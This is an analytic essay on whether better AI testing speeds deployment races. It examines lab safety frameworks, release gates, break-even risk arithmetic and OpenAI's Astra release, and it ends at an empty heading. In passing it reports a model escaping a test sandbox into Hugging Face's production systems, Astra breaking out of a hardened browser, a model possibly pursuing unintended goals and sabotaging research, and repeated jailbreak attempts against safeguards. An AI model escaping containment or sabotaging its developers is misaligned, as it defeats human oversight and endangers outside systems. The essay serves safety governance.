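# Does Better AI Testing Infrastructure Speed Up Deployment Races?

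## What is AI testing infrastructure, and what is a deployment race?

AI testing infrastructure is the shared tools, sites, staff and procedures that companies and governments use to find out what an AI system does, before or after people start using it. Most of it exists to make AI safer, but it can also speed up or delay a system's release. Suppose a company has finished training a new model and its safety tests take six weeks. Then a new tool runs the same tests in one week. The company can spend the other five weeks on more tests, to look for faults it had no time to look for before. Or it can release the model five weeks sooner, which will look very attractive if a rival is close behind.

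The company could also do some of each, releasing slightly safer models more often. Total risk then falls only if the lower risk of each model more than offsets the extra releases. The break-even condition is the point at which the two effects cancel out.

### The tools and the sites

An evaluation suite is a set of tests that people run on an AI model to measure its abilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. *Safety by Measurement*, a review of the field by Grey and Segerie (2025), gives many examples, including MMLU, which measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams in 57 subjects. Suites aimed at safety check things like whether a model can break into computers. Grey and Segerie point out that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can never prove that it lacks one. So even with faster tools, somebody has to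 decide when to stop testing.

A technical sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to let a model act without reaching outside systems. In the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its hacking ability and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Taylor (2026) reports in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

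A regulatory sandbox lets firms try a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016, where financial firms try out new services on real customers. Unlike a technical sandbox, which keeps a system away from the public, a regulatory sandbox lets some of the public use a product early, under certain conditions.

A test range is a physical or simulated site where people try weapons, drones or cyber tools under realistic conditions. White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the US military has tested rockets and missiles since the 1940s, is a classic example. NATO has a newer, more scattered version, a network of test centres within its Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic. NATO leaders endorsed the accelerator's charter in 2022, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.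 Because NATO put the centres inside an accelerator, it presumably expects testing to help new technology reach users sooner.

Software can be shared infrastructure too. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists the office's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme as a source of products for testing models and reproducing the results.

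### Tests that inform and gates that stop

Many tests only provide information, and whoever receives the result can still release the system. A release gate is a rule that bars a company or an army from releasing a system until it passes a stated test or review. A gate can use the same questions and staff as a test that only informs, but a bad result then blocks the release.

The US government's scheme for advanced models gives it information but no power to hold a model back. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Under this arrangement, the government gets access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before the developer passes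 them to other trusted partners. This is a pre-release access window, a period in which outside testers or a government can examine a model before it comes out. The order says that none of this authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Testers who find something alarming can still warn the company, and ignoring the warning would be a political risk, so the test may carry more weight than its legal status suggests.

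Some rules fall in between. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the European Commission's framework requires companies to explain in their model reports why they decided to release a model. This doesn't force a company to hold back a model with a worrying score, but having to justify the release in writing might change a few decisions.

A developer can set a gate for itself. Grey and Segerie use the term "evaluation gates" for policies such as those of the AI company Anthropic, under which a model has to pass tests in areas like cybersecurity and biosecurity before development continues. But the developer can also change its own rules. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) makes these commitments slightly more binding. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with civil penalties for violations. The developer still writes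 the framework, though, and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers can also act together. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in July 2026.

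A customer can set a gate by refusing to buy AI systems that lack test evidence. Taylor, who helped establish the US government's AI testing centre, wants federal agencies to require this evidence for the systems they buy. The proposal is modelled on FIPS 140, a standard for encryption products. NIST, the US standards agency, has run the validation scheme for that standard since 1995. A buyer's gate blocks a sale but not a release, so a company with plenty of other customers can ignore it.

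A government can set binding rules for every developer in its jurisdiction, whoever the customers are. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposes such rules for the United States, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

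### Races and the time to fielding

A deployment race is a contest in which each side gains by releasing or fielding a system before its rivals, which tempts each to accept more risk. The sides may be armed forces or frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models). The definition includes both competition and the temptation to accept more risk because firms often hurry without cutting back on safety, and a firm can be careless even when it has no rival.

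Many people inside the AI industry think it fits the definition. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports insiders saying that the race between labs and between countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives".

Amodei (2026) also thinks that competition can spread responsible practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to keep up. His main example is hiring. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is one executive's account of his own firm, and he has a stake in its being true. He admits that the method works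 best for the company in front, and that being in front "also accelerates the field".

Time to fielding is the time from the start of development to use, including queues, tests and repairs. In the opening example, suppose development takes 30 weeks, tests take six, and repairs take four. The new tool cuts the total from 40 weeks to 35, or by an eighth. Tests that took just as long but caught the faults early enough to avoid the repairs would save four weeks, nearly as much. Taylor makes a related point about chipmakers, who measure at every step and so learn which step failed while they can still act on it. Frontier AI evaluation, by contrast, still happens largely at the end of development.

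### Use inside the company and release to the public

"Actual use" can start well before public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be used this way first. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider definition that covers any model doing privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or producing training data, even if outsiders can also use it. The wider definition seems better for assessing risk, since a model sold to the public may have far more access inside the company than any customer would give it.

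The law often treats a model as deployed only once it is released outside the company. California's act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, though giving it to an outside evaluator does not count. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The act has a separate, more private requirement for internal use, under which large developers must assess the risk of catastrophe and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office in writing.

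AI models can cause harm before public release as well as after it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists several ways an unreleased model can hurt people. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model itself might pursue goals its makers never intended and sabotage their research. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent these harms. METR still regards such tests as probably necessary, but also wants labs to check for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Protection inside the labs looks patchy. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

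Developers in a race also benefit from using their models internally before release. Anthropic reported that its staff became on average four times as productive with a model called Mythos Preview (cited in Charnock and colleagues), which the company was using widely while still developing it. Stix and colleagues fear a "winner takes all" pattern in which the leading lab uses its best systems to pull further ahead and offers less and less to the public. Requiring tests before public release would do little to prevent this. In the opening example, the developer may already be using the model to help build its successor during the six weeks of tests.

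Anthropic has put a small delay at this earlier point. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scornful of the pledge in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, where he reckons that 14 days for each of six generations of models adds up to 84 days. The pledge is also not a gate in the sense used above, because it sets a waiting period but no test to pass.

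### A brake, an accelerator, or a question of control

President Trump has argued that testing could slow AI deployment. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an earlier version of the executive order because it "could have been a blocker", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. The draft would have let companies submit models to security agencies up to 90 days before release, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), but it was voluntary, so Trump saw a risk of delay even in optional testing. His worry is reasonable, because companies can come to be expected to take a voluntary test, and three months is a long time in this industry. Amodei, who proposed an aviation-style regulator,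 also treats testing as something that slows deployment, but he thinks the delay is worthwhile.

Claudia Wilson, a policy analyst, argues nearly the opposite in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024). She puts the price of a good set of pre-release tests at about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini. In her view, testing at that price could hardly slow anyone down, and it would build the trust that businesses need before they adopt AI. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, likewise calls trust "crucial to confident adoption". The trust argument is plausible. The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because a racing company is short of time rather than money, and even an inexpensive test can take six weeks. Wilson also suggests that Congress could allow companies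 to release the most powerful models only once the models pass their tests or have suitable safeguards.

The remaining view is that the effect depends on who controls the release decision. Amodei comes close to this view in his November essay, where he writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether the company that built it is "willing (or required)" to hold it back at a sign of trouble. Taylor has a similar concern about the standards body that Hassabis proposed. The labs would fund it and choose which models to submit, which "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Taylor is writing about control of the measurement, which comes before the release decision, but a company that controls the measurement has a good deal of influence over that decision.

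The effect of the five spare weeks depends on who controls the release and by what rule. A developer who is racing and answers to nobody will probably use them to release the model earlier. It may also take more risks elsewhere because the model now seems safer, a habit known as risk compensation. A state that requires the model to pass a test would also allow release five weeks early, but only if the model passed. If the state instead set aside a fixed number of weeks for testing, the faster tool would not change the release date, and the testers could use the spare time for tests they previously had to skip.

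## How can better testing change the time to release?

Suppose a developer has no rivals to hurry it. Its time to release is the time it spends building the model, waiting for tests, running them, and fixing the faults that testers find. Faster tests bring the release forward only if testing is on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. If the developer also needs more data-centre capacity before it can serve customers, and that capacity arrives in October, finishing the tests in August rather than September doesn't change the release date.

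Ordinary software offers some evidence on how often this happens. Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, studied 87 open-source projects before and after they adopted a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. After adoption, only 51.3% of the projects delivered finished changes to users faster. The median number of releases per year went from 12.03 to 10.15, which was not a statistically significant difference, but each release contained 3.43 times as many changes. Still, 77% of the contributors surveyed agreed that automated testing shortens delivery.

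Guo and Leitner (2019), in *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time*, had already checked an earlier version of this result, using 28 similar projects that never adopted such a service as a control group. They found that delivery time depended more on when in the release cycle a change arrived than on automated testing, so the release calendar was often the main constraint. But they also mention earlier research in which projects with automated testing released twice as often, so the question is still open. Many open-source projects also have little commercial reason to hurry, whereas an AI company would probably be more inclined to use the time saved to release earlier.

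### How much time and money testing takes

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published figures on how long outside testers get with a model before release, using an AI model for the research and then spot-checking it. METR had seven days with a version of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and spent three weeks on GPT-5 that summer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The European Union's code of practice, by comparison, considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk.

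If a model takes a year to develop and outsiders test it for a week, making their tests instantaneous would shorten the time to release by at most 2%. When testers have so little time, a faster tool mainly lets them do more in the same week. This estimate excludes the companies' own tests, which may take much longer.

Money is even less of an obstacle, on Wilson's figures. Her $235,000 set of tests costs 0.3% of the $78 million she gives for training GPT-4, and she expects that share to shrink as training gets more expensive. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that training costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027. At one billion, Wilson's tests would cost about 0.02% as much as the training.

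But tests are getting more expensive too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance was falling, but the overall cost of running benchmarks was rising because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, one evaluation of Claude Fable 5 cost $3,272, against $44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Tests of agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, are especially expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks once. Running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Repeats matter because agents' results vary between runs. On one benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times.

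Investigations can cost more than Wilson's whole set of tests. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is still only 0.4% of a $100 million training run. By contrast, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a personal blog post by mxschons, puts safety testing and quality assurance at 50–90% of the cost of developing a drug. Even if that is a big overestimate, the share is far larger than in AI.

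So Wilson seems right that the cost of testing will not slow a frontier lab, but outside testers are short of money. In July 2026, some of them told Axios that good security benchmarks were becoming too expensive to build (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers also often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they finish. More money and better access could therefore save time, even though the sums are trivial compared with the cost of training.

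### Routes to an earlier release

The most obvious way is automation. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system for attacking its own safeguards had taken a day or two to match or beat what outside bug hunters found over weeks or months. These safeguards were already in use, so the result does not show that automation brought any release forward. OpenAI credits automation for its shorter tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported in 2025 that GPT-4 had six months of testing and the later o3 only days. But people involved said the testing had also become less thorough, so some of the time saved probably came from testing less.

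Some tests are much easier to shorten than others. According to Hugging Face, researchers can cut the computing for simple question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks the factor is only 2 to 3.5, and tests in which the agent has to train a model can barely be shortened. This is a problem because many of the most worrying abilities, such as breaking into computers, involve long tasks. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a tool that helps a bit. It ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and spends the computing where uncertainty remains high.

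Developers can also save time by finding faults earlier. OpenAI replays past conversations with a candidate model in place of the old one to see how it would behave in realistic use. The company says this revealed new kinds of misbehaviour before release and blind spots during development. Engineers can often fix a fault alongside other work if they find it while still building, whereas one found in the last week adds its whole repair time to the schedule.

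Faster tests can shorten the wait for a test by much more than they shorten the test itself. In the simplest textbook model, requests reach one test site at random and tests vary randomly in length. The average wait is the average test time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the time that the site is busy. If tests take a week and the site is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is nine weeks. If the test time halves and the number of requests stays the same, the site is busy 45% of the time and the average wait falls to about three days. These figures are illustrative, and developers would probably respond to shorter waits by sending more models. Sharing results can remove some queues altogether. Scale AI, a company that has worked on tests with the US government, has promoted a scheme in which developers test a model once and can share the results with safety institutes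 in several countries.

Finally, test evidence can shorten the wait between release and use. A bank may spend months checking a new model before its staff can use it, and an insurer may want similar evidence before it covers the bank. If both accept the developer's tests, these checks can be much shorter. A regulator that accepts the tests can also decide sooner.

### Routes to a later release

Better tests also find more faults, which take time to repair. Testers found some dangerous abilities in GPT-4 only two months into the six months of tests, according to a source quoted by Windows Central. A one-month test could have missed them, and the developer would not have known to repair them.

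Better testing can delay a release by showing that a model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies under which a developer halts deployment if its safeguards are not good enough for the risks. Weak tests make it easier to stay under such a threshold. AISI has found that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what the newest agents can do. A tester with a bigger budget may therefore find that a model needs safeguards nobody has built yet, and building them could take longer than all the testing.

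Better tools also lead people to demand harder tests. Many models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the results say little about how they differ. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of one, in which models must exploit serious, unpublished flaws in software. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A developer that saves four weeks on the old test may spend them all on the new one. (It may also use tests as training material, which is a separate problem.)

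annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed minimum wait that faster tests could not shorten. It would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Until it ended, the developer could use a new version of a model only for safety testing, even inside the company. The clock would start when the developer filed a digital fingerprint of that version with an auditor.

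### One model under two test regimes

This example adds a queue and illustrative dates and risks to the earlier one, in which a tool cuts six weeks of tests to one. The developer starts building the model on 4 January 2027 and finishes 30 weeks later, on 2 August. Without the tool, the developer waits two weeks for a test slot, tests the model for six weeks and spends four weeks on repairs. The model comes out on 25 October with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident.

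| Test regime | Tests end | Release | Weeks from start | Risk of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tests | 27 September | 25 October | 42 | 1% |
| Fast tests, saved weeks spent on release | 23 August | 20 September | 37 | 1% |
| Fast tests, saved weeks spent on further testing | 27 September | 25 October | 42 | 0.6% |
| Fast tests, further testing, two extra weeks of repairs | 27 September | 8 November | 44 | 0.6% |

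Further testing leaves the release date unchanged only if the extra repairs fit into the original four weeks. If the repairs take longer, the release comes later with the faster tool than it would have with the slow one.

The model can come out on 20 September only if everything else is ready by then. Suppose preparing the launch takes ten weeks from 2 August, in parallel with the tests. The model then can't come out before 11 October, and the five weeks saved on testing bring the release forward by only two.

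### The break-even condition

When the risks are small, yearly risk is roughly the risk per release multiplied by the number of releases per year. If better testing cuts the risk per release by a fraction d, while the number of releases per year rises by a fraction s, the new yearly risk is (1 − d)(1 + s) times the old one. Yearly risk falls only if this product is below 1, which means s must be less than d/(1 − d).

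In the example above, further testing cut the risk from 1% to 0.6%, so d is 0.4 and yearly risk stays the same if the developer makes about 67% more releases. With 50% more releases, the product is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so yearly risk falls by 10%. With 80% more, it is 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, so yearly risk rises by 8% even though each release is safer.

For a developer that works on one release at a time, yearly risk falls only if the risk per release falls by a larger fraction than the time to release. If that time falls from 42 weeks to 37, a cut of 12%, the risk per release must also fall by 12% to keep yearly risk the same. If the risk per release doesn't fall at all, yearly risk rises by about 14%.

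Frequent updates differ because faster testing allows more releases. For example, an update might need four weeks of building and repair and five weeks of tests (these figures are again illustrative). Cutting the tests to one week shortens the cycle from nine weeks to five and allows 80% more releases. Cutting them to two weeks allows 50% more. If d is 0.4 in both cases, yearly risk rises with one week of testing and falls with two.

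So faster testing can increase yearly risk most where tests take up a large share of the cycle. For a big new model with a short test period, it can do only modest harm this way, at least until rivals respond. The least reliable input to any such calculation is d, which is very hard to measure because serious accidents are rare.

### Exposure, irreversible harm and time to prepare

The formula doesn't account for how many people use each release, but a model with a billion users can do more damage than one with a thousand. If good test results attract 30% more users to each release, and risk grows in proportion, the product rises from 0.9 to 1.17, and the extra trust cancels the safety gain. More frequent releases could also be smaller, with less new in each to go wrong. But in the open-source projects Bernardo and colleagues studied, releases became much bigger while their frequency stayed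 about the same, so the number of releases can be a poor guide to how much has changed.

Harms also differ in whether they can be reversed. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded or bring back people killed by a weapon its model helped build. For such irreversible harms, a lower yearly average is not much comfort, and it makes sense to demand much more than break-even.

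Five weeks' less notice also gives defenders five weeks less to patch software before criminals get the model. But *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that holding models back can leave society less prepared, because fewer defenders can use them and the public doesn't see what AI can do. Its author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but is unsure about the next few years.

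The post's main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally since 24 February 2026 and had still not released to the public four months later. The formula includes none of the pre-release risks that METR lists. The post tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows development and internal use.

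## How do AI companies use tests when they decide to release?

Most frontier labs have written policies on what they will do if tests show that a model is dangerous. These policies, called safety frameworks, are the closest thing the industry has to release gates. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had one. Each company writes its own framework, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

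Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use roughly the same method. Each company picks a few ways a model could do enormous harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the harm becomes realistic. If a model crosses the threshold, the company is supposed to have suitable safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model. So a bad test result usually makes a release conditional on safeguards rather than ruling it out, and a company that already has those safeguards can keep to its schedule.

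### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework applies only to very large harms, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

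Before releasing a model, OpenAI decides which scores on its automated tests would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold, and then runs the tests. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and can either accept them or ask for a "deep dive" to check whether the model has really crossed a threshold. In a deep dive, human experts probe the model's abilities or outsiders run slower studies, some of them in laboratories. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews the safeguards. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

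Faster tools could save time in both automated tests and safeguard checks. Reusing safeguards also saves time. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones because it can carry over those it built for earlier models. The first model to cross a threshold may therefore take a long time to release, and later models at the same level much less.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, Google first checks whether the model has become materially more capable, based mostly on measures such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google also sets "alert thresholds" that should give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Skipping some full assessments is a sensible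 way to save effort, but the alert thresholds must leave enough margin for how much models improve between assessments. Google's safeguards against misuse apply only to external release, so a model that crosses a misuse threshold can be used internally without them, though it still needs protection against theft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on any single test. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its public models and its riskiest internal ones that explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. A model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors gets its own analysis when it is released, but the main review follows the regular schedule. A faster test would probably make a Risk Report more thorough without making any release earlier.

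Anthropic's policy at first required a comprehensive assessment after three months of improvements to a model, even without a large increase in computing power. In October 2024 Anthropic extended this to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams test so often that they had less time for deeper tests and better methods. The change also made the rule less demanding, which gave the company another reason to favor it. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that Anthropic's testers were short of time and would have used a faster tool to test more deeply.

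All three frameworks leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google's must bring it to an "acceptable" level, and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that OpenAI's version "isn't much of a commitment". That seems a fair reading of the text, though a company could apply a vague standard strictly. The vagueness matters most when a rival is about to release, because a company then has the most reason to find its own safeguards sufficient.

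### What a rival's release can change

A competitor's behaviour can affect what each of the three companies requires of itself. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework focused on this line.

OpenAI's conditions are that it must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, publicly announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These are real constraints, but the last one may still allow a large drop in protection. Suppose two labs both block 95% of dangerous requests, and one of them rushes out a model that blocks 60%. The other could then drop to 61% and still be more protective. Whether it did so would depend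 on how it judged the overall risk, and it could argue that criminals will use the weaker model anyway.

Google uses a similar argument without those conditions. When it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models". Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are already out with few safeguards.

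Anthropic has changed its position the most. In its original 2023 policy, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

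That leaves out the case most people worry about in a race, where a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to. Its reason is that if careful companies stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now also requires its board and an independent trust to approve any decision to go ahead that depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose.

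The argument is reasonable for a single lab. A lab that pauses for a year may lose the customers, staff and influence it needs to make the technology safer, and the dangerous model may arrive at about the same time anyway. But every lab can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none pauses.

Better testing could help here even if it saved no time. OpenAI can use its clause only if it can show that a rival's safeguards are worse, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If independent testers measured every company's safeguards in the same way, a lab could not relax its own because of a rumour. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would also mean more, because there would be some way to identify them.

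### Testing times and release frequency

According to The Decoder, by April 2025 OpenAI had reportedly cut its safety reviews from six months for GPT-4 in 2023 to a few days for o3. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blamed the voluntary system for the short testing windows. Companies don't have to give testers access, he told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side". If he is right, faster tools will not give outside testers more time, because the company decides how long they get.

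These reports suggest that testing time has fallen, at least at OpenAI, but they are too uneven to measure by how much. The six months reported for GPT-4 covered the company's whole effort on a new kind of system, and OpenAI presumably spent some of that time inventing tests it could reuse on later models. The report of only days for o3 came from people involved in testing it, who may have seen only part of the process. METR also had more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5, so not every testing period has shrunk.

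Release frequency is easier to observe. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. That is about one model every 12 days. A company that spent the European code of practice's 20 business days, or four weeks, testing each model could not keep up this pace if it tested them one after another.

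Google may have tested several models at once, or started long before the first release. It may also have counted some of the four as later versions of a model it had already assessed, in which case its framework would have allowed the lighter check. This third possibility would reduce the amount of testing per release without shortening any test. A company that splits one big release into four smaller ones may do one full assessment instead of four.

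Testing tools may not have caused the faster releases. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It then built automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence". On this account, the pressure for frequent releases came first. Without the automated tests, OpenAI would have had to release less often or test each model less. If it would have released less often, the tools did speed up deployment. But in a race it seems more likely that it would have tested less, in which case the tools made each release safer.

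### How tests delayed OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI expanded its safety testing, slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

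OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test was quick, but the perfect score mostly showed that it had become too easy. The tests that followed needed a lot of human work. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tried it against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

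On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released the model to a limited group of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The limited release came 27 days after the first warning.

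This is good evidence that a test result can delay a valuable product at a company in a close race. But the tests were not the only cause of the delay. A spokesperson said the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because OpenAI had paused everything after the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI did not give the original release date, so it is impossible to say how much of the delay the tests caused.

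The case also shows how flexible a framework can be. For a model at the Critical level, the 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards such a model would need. The company expected to update the framework before it reached that level. In mid-August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, while some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls. So OpenAI worked out what the Critical level required while preparing a Critical model for release, and then judged for itself that it had met the standard.

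Accounts also differ on who was doing this work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI did accept some substantial delays and extra computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error. The company held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. New systems that watch for dangerous behaviour use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. A faster test would not reduce that computing use, which continues for as long as people use the model.

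### Releasing a model to some people first

OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic had done something similar with Claude Mythos. In June it released a safer version to the public, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

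Anthropic now does this routinely. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Here the test results affect who gets a model as well as when. If Anthropic had to offer a single version, it would have to remove the dangerous abilities or wait until it could trust the whole public with them. With two versions, most customers get most of the model sooner. Defenders also have time to patch their software, because they get the full model before criminals do. A staged release is slower than releasing everything at once but faster than holding the whole model back until everyone can have it.

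The approach depends on how well the safeguards work. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as monitoring suspicious accounts, so the true figure could be much lower. The safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI expected them at launch to "create more friction than we ultimately intend".

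### Changes in the models themselves

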